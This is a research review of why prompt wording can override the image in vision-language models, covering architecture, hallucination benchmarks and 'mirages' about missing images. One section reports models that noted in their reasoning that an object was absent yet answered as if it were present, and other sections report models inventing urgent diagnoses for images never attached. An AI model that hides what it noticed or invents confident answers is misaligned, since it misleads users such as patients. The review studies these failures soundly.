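# Why the wording of a prompt can override the image in vision-language models, and what the modality gap has to do with it

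## How a vision-language model combines an image with a prompt

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. Given a picture and a prompt, it writes an answer piece by piece. The answer might be a caption, a count, or a reading of a chart or an X-ray. It depends on both the picture and how the prompt describes the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model correctly answers three when asked how many waterlilies a photograph contains, but the same model describes four when asked to describe "the four waterlilies in the image".

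An image-referencing phrase is a part of the prompt that refers to the image or to something supposed to be in it, such as "the four waterlilies in the image", "the chair" or "this X-ray". Such phrases usually carry a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted without asserting it. "What colour is the chair?" presupposes that there is a chair, and the request about the waterlilies presupposes that there are four.

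The fourth flower is a hallucination, a statement about the image that the image does not support. Prompt sensitivity is the broader term for how much a model's answers change when the wording changes and the image stays the same. Some sensitivity is harmless, since a request for a long description should get a different answer from a request for a short one. Sensitivity becomes a problem when the wording changes which objects the model reports.

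### From pixels to one sequence

Most open vision-language models join a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA, an early open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023), is a simple example. Its projector is a single matrix that connects an existing vision encoder to an existing language model.

The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its layers then let the patches exchange information, so the vector for a patch of petal also reflects the flower around it. LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA that much hallucination research relies on, divides a 336 by 336 pixel image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 in all (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026).

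LLaVA's image encoder comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Many later models also use an encoder from CLIP or a relative such as SigLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it learns from pictures paired with captions. Its contrastive training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, counts this method among the field's key developments because it puts images and text into one shared space. The training objective favours features that distinguish one caption from another, which don't necessarily include an exact count of flowers.

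The projector comes next. The encoder's vectors do not fit the language model's input, so LLaVA multiplies each by a learned matrix:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the patch vectors from the encoder, W is the projector, and H holds the image tokens, which are the vectors that represent image patches in the language model's input sequence. Image tokens have the same number of dimensions as text tokens, the vectors that represent words or pieces of words in the prompt and answer. An image token doesn't have to match any word in the vocabulary.

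Image tokens and text tokens then form one sequence, which the language model continues. At each step, it computes a probability for each possible next text token, given the image, the prompt and the answer so far. This rule doesn't give the image priority over the prompt. Once the model has written a word such as "four", that word becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer.

In LLaVA, the encoder and the projector do not receive the prompt. The photograph of the waterlilies would therefore produce identical image tokens under both requests, and the difference between "three" and "four" would have to arise inside the language model. The encoder may still contribute to the error by representing the number of flowers so weakly that the language model can recover it when asked directly, but a misleading phrase can override it.

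The three parts also receive different amounts of training. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on about 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. Text-only versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had written those examples from captions and object coordinates, without the pictures. Newer models get far more training with images. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL's projector first trained alone on about 67 billion tokens. All three parts then trained together on roughly a trillion tokens of mixed image and text data.

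The number of image tokens varies widely. Google's Gemma 3 pools 4,096 patches into 256 image tokens (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one image token, which gives 784 tokens for an image of 896 by 896 pixels (*VTCBench*, 2025). In most sizes of Gemma 4, developers can cap the number at settings from 70 to 1,120 (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

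Some recent models drop the separate encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (Ogata and Nakashima, 2026) distinguishes models with an encoder from models that turn images into discrete codes and models that take in nearly raw patches. Gemma 4 12B is of the last kind. It uses one matrix of 35 million parameters in place of the 550-million-parameter encoder found in the larger models in its family.

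Ogata and Nakashima tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify, at each layer of a model, which of 31 concepts an image showed. In Gemma 4 12B, its accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, it was already 94.2% at the input. They also asked Gemma whether the thing in the picture was alive, while adding noise to its image tokens at one layer at a time. Noise at any layer up to about the 23rd reduced accuracy to that of always giving the more common answer, but noise at later layers had no effect on accuracy. The information needed for the answer had therefore already passed to other positions in the sequence by then.

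This kind of detail is often missing for the best-known commercial models. For example, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) notes that Gemini's architecture is undisclosed. Claims about mechanism are therefore based mainly on open models, most of them much smaller than the frontier models of late 2026.

### How attention divides between image and text

Inside the language model, information moves between tokens through attention. Each layer contains many attention heads, small units that move information from some tokens to others. When the model is about to write the next word, a head gives every available token a score for how well it matches what the head is looking up. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

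weight of token i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The head then adds up the information from all the tokens in those proportions. The weights depend exponentially on the scores, so modest differences in score become large differences in weight.

An illustrative calculation, with invented scores, shows what this can do. Take the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and a prompt of 40 text tokens. Give every image token a score of 0 and every text token a score of 3. Each image token then counts as e⁰ = 1 and each text token as e³, about 20. The text tokens together receive

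40e³ / (40e³ + 576) ≈ 803 / 1,379 ≈ 58%

of the attention, though they make up only 6% of the tokens. With the same scores and Gemma 3's 256 image tokens, the share of the text would be 76%. With 1,120 image tokens it would be 42%. Real scores differ from token to token and from head to head, so none of these figures describes an actual model. They do show that a large majority of image tokens is no guarantee that the image dominates.

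A token's share of attention can also differ from its causal influence, because a head can put a large weight on a token that carries almost no information and a small weight on the few patches that determine the answer. Previous work often finds that over 70% of attention goes to the system tokens, the fixed tokens that come before the image. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) removed the attention to those tokens in the last eight of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, and performance on yes/no questions barely improved. Giving that attention to the image and the question instead helped considerably on most of their benchmarks, so the system tokens affected performance in those layers mainly by taking attention away from the other tokens.

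Researchers have to intervene on a model to establish what influences its answers. The most common method is ablation, switching off one part of the model or removing one part of its input to see what changes. Another is to add or set a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations, to change its behaviour. Rudman and colleagues found that ablating some attention heads substantially changed answers even though those heads' attention patterns showed no visible consistency, so a heat map of a model's attention is weak evidence of why it gave an answer.

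### Language priors and two different gaps

Text can outweigh the image even when the prompt contains no mistake. A language prior is what the model expects from its training on text, before it takes the image into account. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from an older captioning system, which described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" when the image contained no fork. A model that predicted objects from the image alone proposed a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. A model that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone ranked "fork" first, which matches the captioning system's error. In the waterlily case, the false number comes from the prompt itself, so a language prior cannot fully explain the error, though it may make a fourth flower easier to describe.

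Researchers also blame a "modality gap", but they use the term in different ways. In its strict sense, the modality gap is the geometric separation between the region where a model places images and the region where it places text. Some papers use the term for the difference in how well a model uses the same content as text and as an image, such as a table typed into the prompt and a screenshot of that table. This report uses "text-image performance gap" for that second meaning. Rudman and colleagues cite several studies in which models score higher on the text version of a task. The Qwen Team uses "modality gap" more loosely still, for whatever the first stage of training has to bridge between the encoder and the language model.

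One of these gaps is a distance between vectors, and the other is a difference between test scores. The first might cause the second, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### How researchers count hallucinations

Two measures recur in this literature, and both concern objects. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, checks captions against a list of what each picture contains. It comes in two forms:

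- CHAIR per instance = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIR per sentence = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

If a caption describes a woman on a cell phone on a bench, but the image has no bench, one of the three objects is false. The caption scores 0.33 on the first form of CHAIR and counts as a full failure on the second. CHAIR covers only the 80 object types annotated in MSCOCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, so it would miss an invented waterlily.

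CHAIR scores depend on the wording of the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA two instructions that mean nearly the same thing. The share of captions containing a hallucinated object rose from 32.7% with "Generate a short caption of the image" to 62.7% with "Provide a brief description of the given image". The captions also grew by about 40%, and longer captions have more room for mistakes, so the increase may partly reflect length rather than reliability. InstructBLIP, whose captions stayed very short, scored 3.7% and 3.4% on the same prompts. Current work such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) runs CHAIR with one fixed prompt, which makes methods easier to compare but hides the effect of wording.

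Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable alternative. In POPE, a model answers six yes/no questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", about each of 500 MSCOCO images. Half the questions are about objects that are absent. These absent objects have three levels of difficulty: objects picked at random, objects common across the whole collection, and objects that often appear alongside those in the image. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes").

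A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7. This weakens the evidence that POPE is stable. Li and colleagues reworded the question four ways and found that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7, but LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in their main tests. Its score had little room to change, so the result is weak evidence of how a model that discriminates better would respond to rewording.

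POPE's labels also have problems. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked them by hand and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1. Many models already exceeded 90% on both kinds of question. The benchmark is still in use, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists POPE scores of roughly 85 to 92 for its leading combinations of encoder and language model.

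Neither measure directly tests the waterlily case. POPE uses questions about whether an object is present, which don't presuppose that it is, and the usual CHAIR prompts presuppose only that there is an image. A model could do well on both and still answer as if a false count in the prompt were true.

### Four candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for answers that follow the prompt's wording over the image, and more than one may be true. The first is that the modality gap, the distance between the model's representations of images and text, causes the language model to make poor use of the image. The second is that attention heads inside the language model copy words from the prompt, such as "four", into the answer regardless of what the image shows. The third is that training rewards answers that agree with the text, which teaches the model to rely on text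 even when it is wrong. The fourth is that the image tokens represent the image too vaguely, so the model uses the prompt's wording to fill in the missing details.

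## How answers change when the wording about the image changes

Researchers measure how often wording overrides an image by keeping the image fixed and changing only the text. They have tested three kinds of change. The first adds a false claim, such as "the four waterlilies" when the image doesn't show four, and a good model should correct it. The second adds pressure, such as "you must give a number", and the model should still admit when it can't tell. The third keeps the question's meaning but changes details such as labelling the answer options "(A)" instead of "A", and the answer should stay the same.

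### One picture and three wordings

If a photograph shows a dining table but no chair, a model given the prompt "Describe the image" can hallucinate a chair only by introducing it itself. The question "Is there a chair?" mentions a chair without assuming there is one, and the correct answer is "no". "What colour is the chair?" assumes there is a chair, so no colour is correct and the model has to reject the question.

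A question about "the chair" presupposes that there is a chair. Phrases like this are definite descriptions, which *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a study of false claims about politicians, lists among the expressions that trigger presuppositions. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) separates existence questions, which ask whether an object is present, from false-premise questions, which require the model to notice without being asked that the object is absent.

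Such questions mislead people too. *PVFH-Bench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites 1975 work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showing that people were more likely to report having seen an absent object after a question that presupposed it. Loftus's subjects answered from memory, though, whereas a vision-language model still has the image tokens when it answers.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) compares the first two wordings on 108 photographs. The model answered "yes" for 7% of the photographs when asked whether a particular absent object was in the image, but never mentioned that object when asked for a one-sentence caption. Part of the difference may be because a one-sentence caption names few objects. LLaVA's longer captions often included absent objects even though the prompt named none.

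For the third wording, *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) gives examples from models built on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model. When asked about a bicycle in a picture of a scooter, or about oranges in a picture of a bowl of strawberries, models trained on ordinary questions and answers described the missing objects. These are selected examples, so they show that the error happens but not how often.

### HalluScope

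Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues measured the rate in *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) using HalluScope, a benchmark released that April. It has two subsets of about 3,000 MSCOCO photographs each. The candidate objects come from MSCOCO's human-made labels in one subset and from Florence-2, an object detector that covers a wider range of objects, in the other. Each photograph comes with three objects: one that is present, a random one that is absent, and an absent one that would fit the scene.

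To find an object that would fit, Khayatan and colleagues measured how strongly objects tend to appear together. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and P(a and b) is the share that contain both a and b. Suppose 20% of images contain a table, 25% contain a chair and 15% contain both. If tables and chairs appeared independently, 5% of images would contain both. The PMI is therefore log(0.15 / 0.05) = log 3, or about 1.1. A PMI of zero would mean that seeing a table gives no information about whether there is a chair.

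Khayatan and colleagues scored each candidate for a photograph by adding up its positive PMI values with all the objects present. They then chose the highest-scoring candidate that they had checked was absent from the photograph. For this check they used Grounding DINO, a model that locates named objects, and gave the unclear cases to a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B.

In a photograph of a baseball game, for example, the objects present included a bat, a belt and sunglasses. The method chose a baseball cap as the plausible absent object, and a statue served as the random one. The photograph then came with four questions:

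- "Does the image contain a baseball bat?" (The bat is present.)
- "Is a statue present in the image?" (The statue is absent and unrelated to the scene.)
- "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" (The cap is absent but plausible.)
- "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" (The question presupposes the absent cap.)

The correct response to the last question is that there is no cap. The table gives the percentage of correct responses on the subset that uses MSCOCO's labels.

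| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Plausible absent object | False presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

All five models did well on objects that were present and on random objects that were absent. They did worse when the absent object fitted the scene, and worse still when the question presupposed that it was there, which lowered accuracy by a further 17 to 48 percentage points. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest of the five, accepted the false presupposition almost every time. The Florence-2 subset shows the same pattern, though Molmo recognised only 76.5% of the time that a random object was absent.

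Khayatan and colleagues conclude that presuppositions in the prompt may cause more hallucination than weak perception or the model's expectations about which objects go together. They also introduce HalluVL-DPO, a training method that makes models reject many more false presuppositions.

### How much of the drop comes from the presupposition

The conclusion is plausible, but the last two columns of the table differ in more than presupposition. Each recognition question came with the instruction "Please just answer yes or no." The presupposition questions allowed free-form answers, and GPT-5 mini both wrote those questions and judged the answers.

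This matters because guessing pays off differently in the two formats. A model that guesses "yes" or "no" at random gets half the recognition questions right. A model that never volunteers an objection gets every presupposition question wrong. Suppose a model can tell that the object is absent in a share k of the images and guesses evenly in the rest:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

If InternVL3.5-8B guessed evenly between the two answers whenever it couldn't tell which was right, its score of 64.9% would mean that it could tell in only about 30% of the images, less than the 41.6% of false presuppositions it rejected. Real models don't guess evenly, so 30% is not a serious estimate of what the model perceives. But the calculation does show that the 23-point gap between its two scores doesn't measure the presupposition's effect.

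GPT-5 mini was instructed to treat an ambiguous answer as not asserting the object's presence, so vague answers counted as successful rejections. The true rejection rates may therefore be lower than those in the table. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on plausible absent objects may also be too high, because that model helped decide which objects were absent.

CP-Bench, an earlier benchmark that Khayatan and colleagues also ran, avoids the change of format. It has 750 questions with a true presupposition and 750 with a false one, and GPT-5 mini judged both sets in the same way. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted all the true presuppositions and over 99% of the false ones. Qwen2-VL-7B accepted 88% of the true ones and about 81% of the false ones. Both models therefore went along with the question nearly as often when the object was absent as when it was present. This is better evidence than HalluScope that they fail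 to check presuppositions, but it doesn't show that they would have correctly answered a plain yes/no question about the same objects.

*PVFH-Bench*, from October 2026, tests how the effect depends on the picture. Wang and colleagues took 258 MSCOCO images and paired an object in each with an absent lookalike, such as a newspaper with a magazine. They then asked four questions per image and had one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, grade all the answers. The averages below cover ten models, five of which they also ran in a reasoning mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering:

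- Models confirmed the object that was present 97.4% of the time.
- They correctly denied that the lookalike was present 77.8% of the time.
- They rejected a question that presupposed some other absent object 72.8% of the time.
- They rejected a question that presupposed the lookalike only 43.5% of the time.

The last two figures come from the same question templates, so the change of object alone accounts for the 29-point difference between them. A false presupposition therefore misleads models far more when the image contains something that could be mistaken for the object.

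The effect of the presupposition itself is harder to isolate. The presupposition questions offered two wrong options, as in "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?", so a model had to reject both to answer correctly. HalluScope also has no presupposition questions about random objects for comparison, and *PVFH-Bench* has no plain existence questions about absent objects that don't resemble anything in the picture.

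Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MMOOC*, tested how models handle false premises about images in yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Their score, out of 100, averages how often a model correctly declined to answer and how well it justified doing so. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58.8 on yes/no questions, 22.0 on multiple choice and 86.0 on open-ended questions. Gemma 4 31B followed the same pattern, with 54.3, 34.3 and 83.0. Both models were best at rejecting false premises in open-ended questions, which counts against the idea that HalluScope's low scores come from its free-form format alone. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on yes/no questions, scoring 67.8, compared with 5.3 on multiple choice and 35.0 on open-ended questions. The questions may have differed across formats, so their content could partly explain the gaps.

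These results make it likely that false presuppositions cause errors beyond those that plausible objects already cause. The size of the extra effect is uncertain and varies greatly between models. In *PVFH-Bench*, Qwen3.5-Plus without reasoning rejected 74.8% of the questions that presupposed a lookalike, while Gemma 3 4B rejected 1.9%. These false-premise tests do not include the frontier models released in the second half of 2026, so the current rate at the frontier is unknown.

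### Noticing a flaw without reporting it

A model can accept a false presupposition even when it has read the picture correctly. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question was whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, but the image had no licence plate. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote in its reasoning that there was no plate, then added, "But I have to answer the question." It considered which nearby sign the user might have mistaken for a licence plate and answered "right".

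Reasoning made this kind of error more common. Across the five models that Wang and colleagues ran with and without reasoning, it lowered the rejection rate for questions that presupposed a lookalike from 60.9% to 40.2%. Qwen3.5-Plus's rate fell from 74.8% to 36.8%. More than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors concerned objects that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. Because the models made far more errors on the presupposition questions than on the direct ones, most of the extra errors had to involve such objects.

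Partial corrections also make the scoring less certain. Seed-2.0-Lite, a commercial model from ByteDance, often pointed out the mistake and then gave a location anyway. Its score on the lookalike questions was 68.6% when Qwen3.5-Flash graded the answers and 54.3% when GPT-5.4 mini did. The difference between lookalikes and other absent objects barely changed, from 29 points to 28.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, tested more broadly whether models object to flawed inputs without being asked to look for errors. They gave 14 models 3,146 such inputs, mostly from school and university subjects. Some inputs were vague, and some contained contradictions, for example between the text and the image. Others left out necessary information, sometimes the image itself, or asked for something nobody could work out from the evidence.

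The models pointed out the flaw 33.2% of the time on average. Qwen3-VL-235B did best, at 60.0%. Among the larger commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 40.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 37.4%, while GPT-5.2 scored 28.2%. A model that corrected the flaw without mentioning it received no credit, so these figures understate how often models handled it. Many of the flaws also had nothing to do with the image, so 33.2% is a poor estimate of how often models challenge false descriptions of pictures.

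Li and colleagues compared the written reasoning of five models with their final answers. On average, the reasoning identified the flaw in 47% of cases and the final answer in only 28%. When a model's reasoning identified a flaw, its answer omitted it 46% of the time on average. A test that scores only final answers therefore can't distinguish a model that missed a false presupposition from one that identified it in its reasoning but accepted it in its answer.

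### Pressure to answer

A prompt can also push a model to answer without adding any new claim about the image. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested this in January 2026 with Ghost-100, a set of 600 synthetic images that each lack the detail the prompt asks for. One image might show a badge with an illegible name, and another a clock without hands. Any specific name or time is therefore a hallucination. The prompts have five levels, shown here for the badge:

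1. Passive observation: "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No."
2. Permissive request: "Please attempt to transcribe the name printed on the badge."
3. Instruction: "Accurately transcribe the name printed on the badge shown in the image."
4. Enforcement: the prompt tells the model that it is "required to provide the transcription".
5. Coercion: the model must provide the name immediately, "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

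Hong and colleagues tested MiniCPM-V 2.6, Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Human annotators decided whether each response made up the missing detail. GPT-4o mini, which did not see the image, separately rated severity from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (an elaborate invention).

The hallucination rate rose sharply from level 1 to level 2 in all three models. It later fell between levels 2 and 3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, between levels 3 and 4 for Qwen2-VL-7B, and at level 5 for MiniCPM-V.

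The sharp rise from Level 1 to Level 2 is weak evidence about the effect of pressure. Level 1 is a yes/no question about whether the name is visible. Level 2 is a request to transcribe the name, which presupposes that there is a readable one. The step therefore adds a presupposition and changes the format at the same time, much as HalluScope does, and the phrase "Please attempt to" applies little pressure.

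Hong and colleagues suggest that the later falls come from safety training, because forceful prompts trigger refusals. This fits one of their examples, in which a model at level 5 replied that the name on the badge was "not to be disclosed" for privacy and security reasons. That response counts as free of hallucination, but it doesn't show that the model had recognised the name as illegible. The explanation fits the two Qwen models less well, because their rates fell at levels 3 and 4, where the wording is firm but not hostile.

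*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, April 2026) expanded the benchmark and tested nine open-weight models on 800 images. The new images show scenes that imply an absent object, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. Fixed rules rather than human annotators determined the hallucination rate, and GPT-4o mini again rated severity.

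Three models hallucinated much more at level 5 than at level 1. The rate rose from 23.1% to 41.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 21.4% to 37.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 38.6% to 63.8% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. Severity rose as well, from an average of 2.39 to 2.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The wording barely affected InternVL2.5-8B, whose rate stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% at every level. Gemma 4 E4B's rate rose from 1.5% at level 1 to 13.5% at level 3, then fell to 0.1% at level 5. The paper gives inconsistent figures for some overall averages, such as both 14.4% and 3.4% for InternVL2.5-8B, so the paper's ranking of the models is less reliable than these figures for individual levels.

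Jiang and colleagues' prompts for absent objects change the rule for answering as well as the tone, although they describe tone as the only thing that varies between levels. The level 4 prompt tells the model to "err on the side of PRESENT" when uncertain, and the level 5 prompt tells it to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that follows these instructions will answer "present" more often even if the tone has no effect on it. Their automated check also found that 83 of the 800 images did not clearly meet the design, so some answers counted as hallucinations may be correct.

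Both studies suggest that firmer wording makes some models invent more, but the effect depends on the model. A lower rate of invention under strong pressure may reflect refusals rather than closer attention to the image. Neither study isolates tone well enough to show why the rates rise and fall.

### Changes that should not matter

Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, measured how much benchmark scores depend on the instructions around a question. They kept the images, questions and answer choices unchanged and tried 61 types of prompt on ten models. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMStar and MMMU-Pro, which use images, and MVBench, which uses video.

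Accuracy changed by up to 15% for some prompts and models. Random variation can't explain shifts of that size, since repeated runs of the open models on MMStar differed by less than 0.3 percentage points. A model's average accuracy across the prompts, leaving out the most extreme results, could also be well above or below its accuracy with the simplest prompt. GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMMU-Pro with the simplest prompt but averaged 57.8% across the prompts. On MMStar, InternVL2.5-1B scored 50.0% with the simplest prompt but averaged 43.6%, while the much larger InternVL2.5-38B fell only from 68.5% to 67.2%.

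Some of the 61 prompts could reasonably change a model's answers. One told the model to act as a careless student who overlooks visual details, and it roughly halved the accuracy of the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Those models were arguably following the instruction. Another prompt added a claim that option A had a 25% chance of being correct. Garbled punctuation and capital letters are better examples of changes that should not matter. They lowered the accuracy of the open models but had little effect on the commercial ones.

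Telling a model to base its answer solely on the image did not reliably help. The instruction lowered the accuracy of the commercial models. Ismithdeen and colleagues recommend it for open models, but in their own results it scored slightly below the simplest prompt on average.

*Promptception* changes the instructions around the question but not how the question refers to the image. The most direct test would change one small phrase, such as replacing "Do you see a chair?" with "Do you see the chair?", or adding or removing "in the image". Both versions could keep the same yes/no format and scoring. Such controlled tests are scarce, and none of the studies above includes one.

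Some benchmarks vary the wording about the image but don't isolate its effect. HalluScope's recognition questions use seven templates, including "Is there a {obj} in the image?" and "Do you see a {obj} in the picture?", but Khayatan and colleagues picked templates at random and reported only combined scores. In Ghost-100, the badge prompt adds the words "shown in the image" between levels 2 and 3, but it also changes from "Please attempt to transcribe" to "Accurately transcribe", so the two effects can't be separated.

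*First Logit Boosting* (2026) examines the word "the" in the model's output, not in the prompt. Hallucination becomes more likely as a description gets longer, but this increase was much smaller in sentences that the model began with "The". The paper suggests this is because "The" leads the model back to things it has already attended to in the image. In a prompt, "the chair" could have the opposite effect by referring to a chair that isn't in the image, so the result doesn't carry over to prompts.

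A small change in wording can also change which answer is right. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (November 2026) tested Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet on optical illusions, each with and without extended thinking. When asked about the physical facts, such as which of two shapes is really larger, the models gave the answer the illusion suggests in at most 13% of cases. When asked how the figure appears, they gave that answer in 71% to 89% of cases, even with the true answer in the prompt.

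The models had the correct fact in the prompt, but the question's framing mattered more, which shows that added text doesn't always determine the answer. The illusory answer is not clear evidence of hallucination, because it can be a reasonable reply to a question about appearance. For Haiku without thinking, it may not even reflect the illusion, since the model's answers barely varied with the features that create the effect.

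## What models say when the prompt mentions an image that is not there

A prompt can imply that it comes with an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" If someone sends that question without an image, the model should reply that no X-ray is attached.

A prompt without an image produces no image tokens, so neither the modality gap nor weak perception can explain why a model reports a fracture. The report must come from the wording of the prompt and what the model learned in training. The modality gap and weak perception could still contribute to errors when there is an image.

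### Phantom-0

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how often models answer such questions as if they had seen an image. They call a confident description of a non-existent image a mirage. Their benchmark, Phantom-0, released in March 2026, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including radiology, licence plates, circuits and paintings. They sent each question as text only, with no system prompt and no hint that an image was missing.

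The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and variants of these, all produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. With no image provided, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate reading BYR 3342 and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked which celestial object the image showed, GPT-4.1 described Saturn's rings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon's craters and Gemini 3 Pro described the polar ice cap on Mars.

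Asadi and colleagues found that a common evaluation prompt, meant to keep models close to the image, made them more likely to invent one. When the instruction "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data" was added, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply, even in the companies' own chat interfaces, where the models had otherwise flagged missing images more often. But that line is false, and a model has some reason to rely on what the prompt states about its attachments.

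The 60% figure depends on how Asadi and colleagues counted mirages. They used GPT-5 to check whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty, and counted every other response as a mirage. The figure is best read as the share of responses that gave the user no warning. It would include a confident one-word answer that described nothing, but not a detailed invention with a hedge at the end.

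### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of missing image, 200 times each: a skin mole, heart trace, brain MRI, chest X-ray and pathology image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common in total. Many of the diseases were urgent, such as melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis.

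Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that this happens because images tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy, so a model that fills in the most likely image for a question will fill in a noteworthy one. This is plausible but untested. The prompt's wording may also have contributed, since it stated that there was one attachment and asked for a "final diagnosis". The test covered only one model, and when a Phantom-0 question asked about a missing chest X-ray, GPT-5 replied that the X-ray showed no acute abnormality.

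### Telling the model that the image is missing

In one comparison in *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues changed only the text. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three multiple-choice benchmarks, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), and MicroVQA (microscopy), without the images. One condition used the usual prompt, as if the image were attached. The other used a prompt that added that the image "has been removed for this question" and told the model to take its best guess.

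Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the prompt mentioned that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, the usual prompt gave higher accuracy in 23 subject categories, lower in five and the same in two. Neither condition included any visual information, so the difference must come from the wording. Benchmark designers often ask models to guess without the image to find questions that don't need one. Because this wording lowers accuracy, the method will miss some of those questions.

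Asadi and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of two modes of operation. They argue that when GPT-5.1 behaves as if there were an image, it draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it knowingly guesses. The experiment can't establish this, because the text that reported the missing image also included instructions to guess and to write down a reason for the choice. Either instruction could lower accuracy. The rest of the prompt still included an instruction to answer based on the image, so the full prompt was contradictory. Adding the instructions one at a time would show which matters. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not identify the internal mechanism.

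*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) studies mirages, where a model answers as if it had seen an image that is not there, in two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. It proposes two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from expectations about the text alone and another in which it builds a false image internally and answers from that.

To test for an internal signal, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times without changing its meaning, then ran every version with and without the image. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in nearly the same words both times, and non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer. For some questions, rewording alone changed the label.

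Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's activations, recorded while it had the image. Given the difference between the two responses in a pair, a classifier was right 96% to 97% of the time on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, but only 71% to 76% on MedXpertQA-MM. The researchers suggest that false internal images are more common on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few clues.

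The labels make the classifiers' results hard to interpret. A model that reads an X-ray correctly may give the same answer it would have guessed without the image, and that answer would be labeled mirage-like. The classifiers could therefore be detecting questions with predictable answers. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds of mirage as a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work.

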